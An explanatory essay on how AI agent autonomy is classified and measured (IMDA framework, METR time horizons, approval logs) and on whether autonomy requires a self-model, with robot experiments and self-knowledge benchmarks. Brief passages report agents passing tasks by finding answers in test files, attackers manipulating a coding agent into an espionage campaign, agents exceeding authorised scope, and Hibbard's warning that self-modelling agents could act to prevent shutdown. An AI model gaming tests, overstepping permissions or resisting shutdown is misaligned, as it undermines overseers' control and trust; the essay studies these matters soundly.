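Singapore has turned some of these ideas into official advice. Josephine Teo, its minister for digital development and information, launched a framework for agents in Davos on 22 January 2026, according to her ministry's announcement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026). The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) developed the framework and revised it in May after feedback from more than 60 companies. The framework is guidance, so ignoring it does not in itself break the law.

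IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) separates an agent's autonomy from its "action-space", which is what its tools and permissions let it do. IMDA also calls the action-space "capabilities", meaning access rather than skill. A software agent that may search and read every file but cannot change any has considerable autonomy in a small action-space. One that can browse the web and modify files but needs approval at each step has a large action-space and little autonomy.

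In IMDA's list of risk factors, autonomy affects how likely something is to go wrong, because an agent that chooses its own steps is less predictable. The amount of damage depends more on other factors, such as whether the agent can write to a system as well as read it, and whether anyone can reverse its actions. A company that cannot review everything could therefore let an agent choose its steps but remove its ability to delete records, which would reduce the possible damage without adding approvals.

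IMDA describes the person's involvement using four roles, adapted from Feng and colleagues' five. A person may approve every action, collaborate with the agent and approve significant steps, approve only critical steps, or observe. IMDA adds that autonomy also depends on the agent's instructions. An agent that has to follow a detailed procedure decides less than one told to use its judgement, even if the person only observes in both cases.

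The framework gives the example of Dayos, a company that uses an agent for internal IT requests. Dayos scored every type of request by how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it and whether a person could realistically check each step. The agent handles about 60 per cent of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, though the employee who made the request confirms the solution and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30 per cent, the agent finds the fault and proposes a repair, which an engineer must approve. The agent may not handle the remaining 10 per cent, which include security changes. The same agent therefore has three sets of permissions, since a single level of autonomy would have been too strict for password resets or too loose for security changes.

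IMDA also considers how developers enforce permissions. A developer can write "ask before deleting anything" in the agent's instructions, but the model may misread or lose track of the instruction. Alternatively, the developer can block the delete command until a person approves it. IMDA recommends the block for higher-risk actions, and advises organisations to refuse an action by default when nobody is available to approve it. An auditor can also test a block by trying the forbidden command.

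### How long a task an agent can complete

None of these schemes measures how much an agent could do if it had every permission it needed. METR's "time horizon" is the best-known attempt to measure this. METR records how long skilled people take to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, then has a model attempt the same tasks without help. The length of a task is always the human time, so an agent with a four-hour horizon might finish a four-hour task in ten minutes.

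Models usually succeed less often as tasks get longer. METR fits this decline with a logistic curve in the logarithm of human time, and the horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent. If h is the horizon and t the length of a task, the curve can be written as

odds of success = (h ÷ t)^b

where b determines how steeply success falls off. On METR's original set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5, a model that Anthropic released in November 2025, had a horizon of 289 minutes at 50 per cent and 27 minutes at 80 per cent. These two points are enough to recover the whole curve:

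1. A success rate of 80 per cent means odds of 4 to 1, so (289 ÷ 27)^b = 4. This gives b ≈ 0.58.
2. For a one-hour task, the odds are (289 ÷ 60)^0.58, or about 2.5 to 1.
3. Odds of 2.5 to 1 are a success rate of about 71 per cent.

With this value of b, doubling the length of a task divides the odds of success by about 1.5. The decline is gradual, so the model would still complete about 43 per cent of eight-hour tasks, but the curve reaches 95 per cent only for tasks of about two minutes. Two minutes is far from the points that define the horizon, so the true rate there could be different, but the calculation shows why "289 minutes" doesn't mean that a job of that length is safe to hand over. Half of the attempts at the horizon fail, which matters to a company that wants to stop checking its agent's work.

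The figure also depends on the tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which used a revised set, put the same model at 320 minutes. In March 2026 METR corrected its statistical modelling, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 per cent. By May METR had put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a later Anthropic model, at 16 hours or more. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so this figure is better understood as a lower bound.

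Scoring can matter just as much. In June METR gave three values for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how it scored the model's attempts, and did not regard them as robust. Suppose an agent makes 100 attempts at eight-hour tasks. It solves 50 properly, fails 30, and passes the other 20 by finding the expected answers in the test files. Its success rate is 70 per cent if those 20 count as successes, 50 per cent if they count as failures and about 63 per cent if the testers discard them. Each choice is defensible for some purpose. Someone who wants to know whether the agent can do the work would count the 20 as failures, but finding the answers also shows a possibly worrying ability.

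If the European Commission used a time horizon for the "level of autonomy" in Annex XIII, it would have to specify the tasks, success rate and scoring rule as well as the number of hours. Otherwise two laboratories could test the same model and disagree about whether it had exceeded the threshold. It is also debatable whether a time horizon measures autonomy at all. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest comparing the length of an agent's tasks with the human effort they require, as a measure of goal complexity rather than autonomy. A time horizon does measure what a model can complete unaided, so it fits autonomous capability fairly well, but it does not measure what a company will let the model do.

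### What happens in use

Assessing how independently an agent acts in practice requires records of its activity. A 2026 Anthropic study measured how long agents ran and how often users approved or interrupted them. These measures are sensible but hard to interpret. An agent may run for an hour because its user trusts it or because the software tests are slow. Frequent interruptions may mean that the user is supervising closely or that the agent keeps making mistakes.

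IMDA also suggests measuring how often reviewers reject or modify the agent's actions (the override rate) and how long they take to respond. A low override rate or very short response times may mean that reviewers approve everything automatically. The two measurements are more informative together. A careful reviewer will seldom reject the actions of a very good agent, so a low override rate is compatible with real oversight. But if the average response time is one second, careful review is a much less likely explanation, unless the requests are trivial.

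Approvals can also become rarer without anyone deciding that they should. IMDA uses CodeBuddy, a coding agent from the Chinese technology company Tencent, as a case study. CodeBuddy can read files without asking. A user's permission to edit lasts for the session, but permission to run a shell command (a direct instruction to the computer) can become permanent for a project or for that command. After a month of ordinary work, the agent may ask far less often than on the first day. To compensate, Tencent monitors commands as they run and asks again if one looks suspicious, even if the user has already approved that type of command. It also explains complicated commands in plain language so that users know what they are approving.

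Users may not know which role they have. Lassiter and Bent describe a 2026 study by Shome and colleagues in which participants were unsure what agents could do and what their own part in the work was. Some misunderstood when they needed to take over. If the user of a level 2 agent expects it to ask for help when it gets stuck, but the agent relies on her to notice, the work goes unsupervised even though the design provides for close collaboration.

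People can also make an agent act more autonomously than its developer intended. Liu and colleagues describe an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. A Chinese state-sponsored group manipulated Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, into attacking about 30 targets, and the agent carried out around 80 to 90 per cent of the operation by itself. In 2026 agents also exceeded the scope their developers had authorised, so a label recording an agent's permissions does not establish how the agent will behave.

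### One coding agent, with and without approvals

Suppose a software company has a coding agent that makes 1,000 tool calls in a typical week. A tool call is a single request to other software, such as to open a file. About 700 of the calls read files, 260 edit code or run tests in a separate copy of the project, and 40 release changes to the website that customers use. A person approves each release and nothing else. The company then switches approvals off. The table is for an agent that can plan and complete open-ended work and that the user can still stop.

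| Classification | 40 approvals a week | Approvals off |
|---|---|---|
| User role (Feng and colleagues) | Approver, level 4 | Observer, level 5, if the user has no other way to step in |
| Autonomy grade (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel) | A.3 | A.4, or A.5 if all oversight ends |
| Allowed level (Zheng and colleagues) | A3 | A4, unless every release is reversible or has another safeguard |
| Capability level (Zheng and colleagues) | C4 | C4 |
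| Human involvement (IMDA) | Approves critical steps | Observes |
| ISO/IEC definition | Automated | Automated |
| AI Act definition | AI system | AI system |

Before the change, a person approved the 40 calls that could reach a customer. Now nobody sees those calls before the agent makes them. The share of all calls that a person approves falls only from 4% to 0%, so by that measure the agent has become only slightly more independent. The share before the change would also have been 4% if the person had approved 40 file readings while the releases went out unchecked, but those approvals would have been almost worthless. A count of approvals therefore means little without a list of what the person approves.

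The agent may not have moved to level 5. Feng and colleagues describe a level 5 agent as one that gives its user no way to get involved except an off switch. Most coding agents accept new instructions while they work, and many stop to ask for a missing password. If this one still does either, it has lost the approvals that define level 4 but is not yet at level 5. A company that uses ARC could therefore keep the password request and argue for level 4 to avoid the high-risk tier, though irreversible releases to the public would probably put the agent in that tier anyway.

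The level that Zheng and colleagues allow depends on whether the harm from a release can be undone. If the company can restore the previous version of the website within a minute, the agent may still qualify for A3 without approvals. But if a release can send emails or charge customers' cards, restoring the old version does not undo the harm, and the agent belongs at A4.

The change does not affect how the agent is classified under either the legal or the technical definition. The agent still does not modify its own goal or domain of use, so it remains "automated" under the ISO/IEC standard. It was already an AI system under the AI Act when a person approved the releases. Of the Code of Practice's two entries for autonomy, only the degree of autonomy has risen. The switch would not change the model's time horizon.

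Someone checking the logs might find that even the autonomy in use had hardly changed. If the reviewer had approved every release for six months, each within a second, the agent was in effect already releasing its own work. But if she had been rejecting three releases a week, the company has removed a safeguard that was catching mistakes.

An autonomy certificate would be hard to apply in this case, because the developer holds the certificate while the customer controls the approval setting. The issuing body could treat the setting as part of the agent's technical specification, so that a level 4 certificate lapses when a customer turns approvals off, but it would then need a way to find out which of thousands of customers had done so. Or it could certify the agent from the start at the highest level that any setting permits, as EASA does with aircraft systems. Every coding agent with such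 a setting might then be certified at level 5, and a buyer could not tell from the certificate whether a particular company's agent still asks for approval before it releases anything.

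## Whether acting alone requires a model of oneself

A permission setting records only what an agent may do without asking, but people tend to infer more from it. If a machine works unattended for hours and adjusts to whatever it meets, it seems natural to suppose that it has some idea of what it is and what it can do. The reasoning is that a system must have a model of its surroundings to act well on its own in changing conditions, and that this model must include the system itself because the system affects those surroundings.

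Researchers have proved versions of the first step, but only under fairly strict assumptions. Their proofs do not establish the second step, which holds only for machines that must keep track of their own condition to succeed.

### The good regulator theorem

The oldest formal support comes from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and animals. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, asked whether anything that keeps a system steady, such as an airport control tower or a brain, has to contain a model of that system. They described the situation with three sets: the events in the system (S), the regulator's actions (R), and the outcomes (Z) that the two produce together. They counted regulation as successful when the outcomes vary as little as possible, which they measured by entropy:

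H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z)

Here p(z) is the probability of each outcome. Entropy is zero when the outcome is always the same and rises as outcomes become more numerous and more evenly spread. According to the theorem, the simplest regulator that achieves the lowest possible entropy follows a mapping from S to R, meaning it has exactly one action for each event in the system.

A heating controller shows how the proof works. Suppose half the days are mild and half are cold. On mild days the house is at 20 degrees with the heating off. On cold days it is at 20 degrees with the heating on and 10 with it off. If the controller tosses a coin on cold days to decide whether to heat, the house is at 20 degrees on 75 per cent of days and 10 on the rest, so the temperature has an entropy of about 0.81 bits. If the controller always heats on cold days, the entropy falls to zero.

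The same reasoning applies to any regulator. If it sometimes responds to the same event with different actions, and these lead to different outcomes, it could make the outcomes less varied by choosing one of those actions more often. The best regulator therefore never mixes actions in this way. If it mixes actions that all lead to the same outcome, it can keep only one of them, which leaves one action for each event.

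In the theorem, "model" means only that list of actions. The controller's model is "on when cold, off when mild". Nobody could use it to work out how fast the house cools or what would happen if someone opened a window. Conant and Ashby nevertheless concluded that a brain must model its environment if it is to be a successful and efficient regulator.

Critics find this sense of "model" too weak to support such a conclusion. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) points out that the mapping can be trivial. If one action is best whatever happens, a regulator that always takes that action meets the definition. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) notes that a thermostat has a model of room temperature in the theorem's sense, yet nobody concludes that it is conscious. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) adds that the theorem depends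 on premises that are very unlikely to hold in real settings.

The theorem also proves less than its title claims, because regulators that are equally good but needlessly complicated need not be models. *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) removes that exception by changing the definition of a model. In this version, an observer assigns each internal state of an agent a set of conditions that the agent "believes" its environment might be in. The assignment is valid if these beliefs change sensibly as the agent acts and receives new sensor readings. The paper proves that an observer can interpret every good regulator this way.

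This covers every regulator, but only by using a weak sense of "belief". A doorstop that holds a door open is a good regulator, so an observer can credit it with a belief about the door, though that belief never changes because the doorstop has only one internal state. A detective who eliminates suspects one by one has beliefs in a much richer sense, and Virgo and colleagues accept that the theorem covers both. They also regard the model as partly the observer's, since someone has to decide what counts as the agent and what it is trying to do.

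Their result does not support the second step of the inference. The theorem applies to an animal that regulates its own body temperature as well as to a thermostat that regulates a room, but in both cases the model is of the environment rather than of the system itself. This is true even of a system whose only task is to look after itself.

### What general agents must learn

More recent theorems use "model" in a stronger sense, to mean something that predicts what will happen. Richens and Everitt, who work at Google DeepMind, studied agents that keep making good decisions when conditions change. Their example is a doctor who sorts patients by risk and moves to a ward where everyone has received a certain treatment. She cannot experiment on the patients, so to decide well from the first day she has to know how the treatment affects their diseases and how those diseases produce symptoms.

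They prove that an agent able to adapt to a large enough set of such changes must have learned a causal model of its environment, which predicts the effects of interventions as well as describing what usually occurs together. They mix different changes in varying proportions, note where the agent's best decision switches, and infer the causal relations from these switching points. If the agent's decisions are slightly worse than the best ones, the errors in the recovered model grow in proportion to the shortfall.

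The proof assumes that the agent knows which change has occurred and that its decision does not affect the facts that determine whether that decision is right. The doctor's risk score meets the second condition, but a robot's movements usually would not. The changes may affect any variable in the environment and may remove some of the agent's information, but Richens and Everitt exclude changes to the agent's own decision.

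Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, extend the approach to agents whose actions do change their environment. They assume that the environment has a finite number of states, that the agent can always see which state it is in, and that it can get from any state to any other. They also assume that the probability of an action leading from one state to another stays the same over time. Each goal the agent receives may be a sequence of many sub-goals or a choice between two such sequences. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine or find an engineer.

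Under these assumptions, an outsider can work out how the environment behaves just by giving the agent goals and watching what it chooses. Suppose a delivery robot can call a lift, which arrives within a minute 70 per cent of the time. An examiner who does not know this figure sets the robot a series of bets. In each one, before calling the lift ten times, the robot must bet on whether the lift will come promptly at most r times or more than r times.

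1. When r is 2, "more than 2" is almost certain to be right, so a competent robot chooses it.
2. When r is 6, "more than 6" is still the better bet, with a 65 per cent chance.
3. When r is 7, "at most 7" has a 62 per cent chance, so the robot switches.

From the switch at 7, the examiner can infer that the lift comes promptly about seven times in ten, without inspecting the robot's software. With more calls the estimate becomes more precise, although the switching point is harder to locate if the robot sometimes chooses the worse bet. By repeating the procedure for every state and action, the examiner can build a complete model of the environment.

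The main theorem limits how wrong this model can be. If P is the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, then

error ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) ÷ ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

where n is the longest sequence of sub-goals the agent can handle, and δ is its maximum failure rate relative to the best possible agent. For the lift, P is 0.7. If n is 101 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most about 0.07. If δ rises to 0.9, so that the robot may achieve only a tenth of the best possible success rate, the limit rises to about 0.20. But it returns to 0.07 if such a robot can keep up even that success rate on sequences of 901 sub-goals. Long tasks therefore require an accurate model even of an agent that often fails.

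The guarantee is weak for rare events. When n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the error for an event with a probability of 0.001 could be almost 0.005, nearly five times the true probability. An agent can therefore meet the theorem's standard without learning much about rare accidents.

It also disappears for agents that pursue only immediate results. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent can perform perfectly on every one-step goal without its behavior revealing anything about the probabilities in its environment. The heating controller needs only to identify the best action now, which is why so little could be attributed to it under the old theorem.

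They tested a simplified version of their method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. The trained agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem did not apply to them. The method still recovered a model with a low average error, which fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

Two papers relax the assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that cannot see everything or that act partly at random. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, assumes only that agents perform well on average, and shows that an agent with an incomplete view of its environment needs a memory that works like a set of beliefs about what it cannot see.

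The first step of the inference is therefore fairly well supported for agents that succeed at many long tasks. But Richens and colleagues show that these agents "contain" a model only in the sense that someone could reconstruct one from their choices. They do not claim that an agent consults such a model when it plans. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) finds the term "world model" still surprisingly ambiguous, with uses ranging from video generators to simulators, so it is worth checking which sense a claim about an AI agent relies on.

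### From the world to the self

All these theorems concern the environment. The delivery robot's choices reveal how often the lift comes, but they need not reveal anything about the robot itself. Nayebi notes that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must distinguish between internal states if none of its goals depends on the difference. If none of the robot's goals depends on the age of its battery, it can excel at all of them without representing the battery's age.

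One could reply that real agents are part of the world they model. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates the difference this makes with two characters. Alexei plays a video game using a screen and buttons, and he never has to think about himself because he is not in the game. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. She is smaller than that world, so she cannot hold a complete model of it, and she is made of parts that can change or work against each other.

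Most formal theories of rational action describe agents like Alexei. The best known is AIXI, an idealised agent that considers every environment a computer could simulate. No computer could run AIXI, so none of these environments contains an agent like it. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) treats this as a failure to model embedded agents.

Emmy has good reasons to think about herself, but Demski and Garrabrant describe problems that an embedded agent faces and do not prove that every such agent has a self-model. Being part of the world is not enough, since a doorstop is part of the world too. For the inference to work, several further premises must be true:

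1. The system reliably reaches its goals in conditions that vary.
2. Something about the system itself also varies, such as its charge, its physical condition, its free memory or how often it makes mistakes.
3. The best action depends on that property, and no fixed action or safety margin works well enough for all its values.
4. Nobody else takes care of the matter, whether an operator, a separate monitor or a designer who has listed the right response to each case.
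5. The system cannot afford to find the right action by trial and error every time the property changes.

If all five are true, the system must contain information about the property and how that property affects the results of its actions, and must use that information to choose what to do. That is a self-model in the sense used here, but only of that one property. For example, a robot may need to predict how far its battery will take it without needing information about who built it.

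In practice the argument often fails because designers have built in a margin or a rule. If the delivery robot charges fully before every trip, it never needs to know its range. If a computer at the depot tracks the battery and sends the robot only on trips it can finish, the robot doesn't need a self-model either. A rule such as "return when the charge falls to 30 per cent" requires self-monitoring, since the robot has to measure its charge, but not prediction. The robot needs a self-model when its range depends on the battery's age, the load and the cold in combinations that nobody has tabulated, and a margin large enough for the worst case would make the robot useless.

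Counting the robot's body as part of its environment might seem to avoid these premises. Mathematically, the theorem of Richens and colleagues treats a battery the same way as a lift. If the state of the environment includes the battery's charge and the goals depend on it, the recovered model will include how the charge falls and rises.

This works for a battery but not for permanent damage. The theorem assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other, and a robot that loses a leg cannot get back to the state of having it. If the description leaves out the leg, breaking it changes the results of the robot's actions, which the theorem assumes stay the same. Damage is perhaps the clearest reason for a machine to have a self-model, but the strongest theorem does not cover it, so the case there has to rest on engineering, particularly the drawbacks of trial and error.

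More self-knowledge does not always help, either. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that can take either five dollars or ten and is designed to get as much money as possible. It looks for proofs about what each choice would bring, and because it is part of the world it reasons about, it can also prove things about its own behaviour. Suppose it proves that taking five dollars brings five and that taking ten brings nothing. It will then take the five, and because it never takes the ten, the statement "if I take the ten, I get nothing" is true in formal logic, where a false condition implies anything. They show that, given enough time, an agent of this design will always find such a proof and take the five dollars. Few practical systems reason like this, but the example counts against the idea that a better agent must have a more complete model of itself.

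### A robot that worked out its own shape

In 2006 Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson, then at Cornell University, built a robot that did need a self-model. It had four legs, eight motorised joints, sensors for the angle of each joint, and two sensors for the tilt of its body. Its program included a list of possible parts but not how they fitted together. That information was consistent with a chain of eight limbs, a branching tree or many other arrangements.

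The robot began with a random movement and recorded how its body tilted. Its software then produced 15 models of the body that might explain the reading. Next it searched for a movement for which the models' predictions differed most, so that the result would rule out more of them. The robot made that movement, revised the models and chose again. After 16 movements, it used the best model to work out a way of walking in simulation, then tried it on the floor.

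The researchers then removed the lower part of one leg. The robot repeated the process starting from its best model, keeping the arrangement of limbs fixed and changing only their modeled sizes. It inferred that one leg had become shorter and worked out a new gait to compensate.

They compared this method with two controls. One control made 16 random movements and built its models afterwards. The other revised its models after each movement but chose every movement at random. All three methods used the same number of movements and roughly the same amount of computation, and each ran 30 times before the damage and 30 times after.

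| Result | Random movements, then modelling | Random movements, modelling after each | Movements chosen with the self-models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that found the correct arrangement | 7 of 30 | 8 of 30 | 13 of 30 |
| Average model error before damage | 9.62 cm | 9.70 cm | 7.31 cm |
| Average error in the length of the damaged leg | 5.60 cm | 4.55 cm | 2.17 cm |

With so few runs, the difference between 8 and 13 correct could be chance. The errors are stronger evidence, because the gap between the methods before the damage was larger than the usual variation between runs. After the damage, the robot's average error in estimating the true length of 9.7 cm was less than half that of the better control.

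The table, however, shows the gain from using self-models to decide which movement to try next, not the gain from having them, because both controls built self-models too. The comparison with having no self-model comes from other research, in which robots needed hundreds or thousands of physical trials to recover from damage. Bongard, quoted in Scientific American, explains that this would be unacceptable for a planetary rover because it might damage itself further or "fall off a cliff".

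Most runs also failed to find the correct arrangement, even with the best method. For the walking tests, the researchers used the run whose candidate models agreed most closely. The robot can measure how much its candidate models disagree, but not how wrong they are. Disagreement and error were moderately correlated across the 30 runs, at about 0.43, so agreement is a useful but unreliable sign that a self-model is right.

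Even so, this is unusually good evidence that a machine relies on a self-model. The researchers could inspect the model, compare it with the real body and watch the gait change when the model changed. They had also arranged the conditions so that the premises held: the body changed, the best gait depended on that change, no engineer supplied a new gait, and the robot had to find one within a few movements.

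Later robots have learned such models from images. In 2022 Lipson and other researchers at Columbia University used cameras to record a moving robot arm. A neural network learned to predict which points in space the arm would occupy for any setting of its joints, to within about 1 per cent of the arm's workspace. The arm could then plan how to reach a target without hitting an obstacle, and detect and locate damage to itself. The network was not limited to a list of possible limb arrangements, so the researchers had to assume less about the body beforehand. However, a neural network is harder to check by eye than a drawing of four legs.

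### Counterexamples in both directions

The self-modelling robot had a model of its own shape but very little context-awareness. It had no camera and could not have distinguished an empty laboratory from a crowded one. Other combinations of self-modelling and context-awareness are just as possible.

| System | Acts without approval | Responds to its surroundings | Self-model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Yes | To one temperature | None |
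| Fenced airport shuttle | Yes | Hardly | None, though it monitors its brakes |
| Chess program | Yes, within the game | To every move | Little or none |
| Four-legged robot | Yes, within the experiment | Hardly | Of its body |
| Chatbot without tools | Hardly | To the conversation | Possibly, of its abilities |

The thermostat and the shuttle act alone for months without a self-model. A defender of the inference might dismiss them as too simple, since the inference was meant for systems that adapt to context. The chess program is harder to dismiss, because it responds to positions that nobody has seen before and plans many moves ahead. It needs a good model of the game to do this, but its own condition hardly affects which move is best, so like Alexei it can usually ignore itself.

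A subtler objection is that planning several moves ahead requires the program to predict its own later moves. Most chess programs simply assume that they will play the best move they can find. This assumption is built into the method and contains no information about the particular program, so it is a poor one if the program blunders when short of time. A program that learned this about itself, and steered towards simpler positions as the clock ran down, would have a small self-model, but a program without one could play just as independently.

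A system may also have a model of itself with almost no permitted autonomy. For example, some tests of language models suggest that a chatbot without tools may be able to predict which questions it will get wrong. Giving it tools would change its permissions but not its model of itself.

Whether a system has a self-model can also depend on where one draws its boundary. In the aircraft landing system, for example, a separate monitor might estimate when the neural network is unreliable. The network has no model of its own reliability, but the network and monitor together arguably do. Virgo and colleagues let the observer choose the boundary, which may be acceptable in a theorem, but an assessor would have to state the boundary before reporting that a product has or lacks a self-model.

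### Why long tasks might favour a self-model

The better argument for linking autonomy with self-modelling is that a self-model becomes more useful as tasks grow longer and less predictable. A robot vacuum cleaner can return to its dock whenever something goes wrong, but an agent that works on a software project for a week will repeatedly run into its own limits when it forgets earlier decisions, runs out of memory for its notes, or makes the same kind of mistake again.

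Suppose an agent has a job with 50 steps, and a single mistake ruins the job. The agent never fails on 40 of the steps, but the other ten involve dates, and it gets each of those wrong one time in ten. Its chance of success is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent. It has time to double-check ten steps, and a check halves the chance of a mistake. If it chooses the ten steps at random, it will check two of the risky ones on average, and its chance of success rises to about 39 per cent. If it knows that it is bad at dates and checks those ten steps, the chance rises to about 60 per cent.

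The agent could get the same benefit without a self-model if a developer found the weakness in testing and added the instruction "double-check all dates". This works as long as the developer can anticipate the weaknesses. In an open-ended task, the agent will meet kinds of work that nobody tested, and its abilities may change as it receives new tools or its memory fills. Fixed instructions then become less adequate, and the premise that nobody else will compensate for the agent's weaknesses becomes more plausible.

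A self-model is likely to help an agent act alone, but that does not make it necessary. A separate program could learn from the agent's logs which steps tend to fail and trigger checks on those steps. The theorem of Richens and colleagues does not show that a self-model is necessary either. It requires a more accurate model for longer goals, but that model need only cover what the goals test, which includes the agent's own weaknesses only if the goals depend on them. Researchers would have to test agents to find out whether training on long tasks produces self-models.

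Developers may not want every kind of self-model, even where it would improve performance. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), Hibbard points out that real agents depend on their environment for resources, and warns that agents which include their own vulnerability in their calculations will take unintended actions to protect themselves. An agent that knows it is bad at dates can check them, but if it also represents how people might switch it off and what this would do to its unfinished task, it could use that information to stop them.

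## Tests of what language models know about themselves

A language model that correctly states that it has no body may only be repeating its training text, and a test of self-knowledge has to rule this out. This problem did not arise with the four-legged robot, because it had no text about its legs and its model of them must have come from its movements.

Researchers have tested whether models know general facts about what they are, the limits of their abilities, their own habits, and what is happening inside them at a given moment. A model can have one of these kinds of knowledge without another, and it can score well on each kind of test without having the knowledge being tested.

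### Questions with fixed answers

In 2024 Laine and colleagues released the Situational Awareness Dataset, a collection of questions about what a model is and its circumstances. As Lindsey (2026) recounts in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, several models, including GPT-4, were fairly good at predicting their own outputs. But when two decision rules suited a scenario equally well, every model did only slightly better than chance at predicting which rule it would follow.

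Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) reused some of these questions in *AwarenessBench*, a larger benchmark of 14,381 items. They tested 18 models, the newest from August 2025, and gave 36 people a subset of 153 questions. The benchmark averages scores for metacognition (thinking about one's own thinking), self-awareness, social awareness and situational awareness. Models scored between 45.8 and 66.1 out of 100 overall, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest.

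Four tasks make up the self-awareness score, and each can be passed in a way that has little to do with self-knowledge.

| Task | What the model does | What else could produce a high score |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal self | Says whether it needs three meals a day, and the like | Text or instructions about what AI systems are |
| Self-recognition | Tells its own continuation of a text from a person's | A good ear for machine-written prose |
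| Self-image | Names a favourite ice cream flavour, and the like, in ten separate sessions | A fixed default answer |
| Knowledge boundary | Answers a hard question, then says in a separate conversation whether it can solve it | Always saying "no" |

Models averaged about 81 on the minimal-self task, where guessing would score 50. Li and colleagues suspect that safety training explains much of this result. They add that some companies reportedly instruct their models to acknowledge having no human-like experience.

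In half of the self-recognition task, the model is given one text it wrote and one a person wrote, and has to match two new texts to the same writers. It can do this by comparing styles, without identifying which writer it is. In the other half, it has to identify which writer it is, but the alternative is always a human, so it never has to tell its own prose from another model's.

The self-image task rewards consistency. A model's score for a question is the sum of p² over all its answers, where p is the share of the ten sessions in which it gives that answer. A model that answers "vanilla" five times and "chocolate" five times scores 0.5. A model that answers "vanilla" all ten times gets the maximum score of 1, as would a program that could only print "vanilla".

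The knowledge-boundary task comes closest to the self-model that would help an agent with a long job, because it asks whether the model can tell which questions it will get wrong. Li and colleagues used 453 expert-level questions and asked each one five times:

score = (right answers with "yes" + wrong answers with "no") ÷ all answers

The paper gives 20.2 out of 100 as the score for random guessing. But by its formula, a model that tossed a coin to decide between "yes" and "no" would average 50, regardless of how many questions it could answer. The paper's breakdown suggests that only five of the 18 models scored above 50. Most of the rest probably claimed they could solve questions that they then got wrong. A model that answered 30 per cent of the questions correctly and always said "no" would score 70, more than any of the 18, without distinguishing the questions it could answer from those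 it couldn't. Comparing how often a model says "yes" to the questions it gets right and to those it gets wrong would be more informative.

The comparison with people is also weak. The lowest-scoring human group beat the median model on self-awareness by 50.6 per cent, but the human figure covers only two of the four tasks. It combines results from the knowledge-boundary task with an assumed score of 100 for self-recognition, a task that only three people had taken in a pilot.

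The situational-awareness score measures more than a model's knowledge of its own situation. The tasks are inferring causes from a passage, recognising a harmful request, choosing a plan for stacking blocks, and judging whether a text comes from training, testing or deployment. Only the last concerns the model's own situation, so a model could raise its score considerably by getting better at planning how to stack blocks.

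### Habits that the training data did not name

Betley and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can describe habits they were trained to have. In one experiment, they fine-tuned a model (trained it further on a small set of examples) to prefer a 50 per cent chance of a large reward to a smaller certain one. The examples contained choices but no description of them. When the researchers asked the model how it decides between lotteries, it described itself as risk-seeking. A model's ability to describe its own behaviour in this way is known as behavioural self-awareness.

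In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) examined how small a change could produce the effect. They used three habits that Betley and colleagues had studied: making the risky choices, writing insecure code, and playing a game in which the model tries to get someone to say a secret word without saying it first.

An adapter is an addition to a model's existing weights, and the smallest one that Bozoukov and colleagues used had a rank of 1. Ordinary fine-tuning of a table of weights with 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns can change all 16 million numbers. A rank-1 adapter adds a table made by multiplying one column of 4,000 numbers by one row of 4,000, so training has to find only 8,000 numbers. They put one such adapter in a single layer. They also tried a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers added to the model's activations,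 which are the intermediate results it computes as it processes text. The results table gives the share of answers that correctly described the habit.

| Habit | Larger adapters in every layer | One rank-1 adapter | One steering vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky choices | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Insecure code | 82% | 85% | 87% |
| Secret word "ring" | 72% | 66% | 66% |
| Secret word "spring" | 68% | 56% | 61% |

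One explanation is that the model could already describe its own tendencies, and the vector gave it a new one to describe. A less interesting explanation is that the vector makes the idea of risk more prominent in everything the model writes. This would lead it both to choose risky lotteries and to call itself risk-seeking, without using any information about itself. An experimenter could distinguish between the two explanations by asking the steered model to describe its user or a historical figure. If it calls them risk-seeking too, the second explanation is more likely.

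Bozoukov and colleagues doubt that the effect shows a unified self. The vectors for risk and for insecure code had nearly unrelated directions. When they applied the risk vectors to questions about code, at most 22 per cent of answers described the coding habit. In the reverse experiment, 10 or 11 per cent described the risk habit. They suggest that models may adopt "context-specific 'self-aware personas'" instead of developing one sense of themselves. Their results count against a single setting that makes a model more self-aware in general, but they don't exclude a common mechanism that reads information about different habits from different places.

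### Predicting one's own answers

Binder and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model knows things about itself that an observer doesn't. They trained one model to predict how it would respond in hypothetical situations, and trained a second model to predict the first one's responses. For example, the models might be asked whether the first model would choose an animal that begins with a vowel if it were told to name one. Models predicted their own behaviour better than other models trained to predict it, which suggests that they were using something besides the training examples.

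Song and colleagues objected that a model is better at predicting models similar to it, and that it is most similar to itself. According to Lindsey, they found that models predicted themselves no better than this similarity would explain. A fair comparison would therefore test a model's predictions about itself against those of a near copy, such as the same model from slightly earlier in training.

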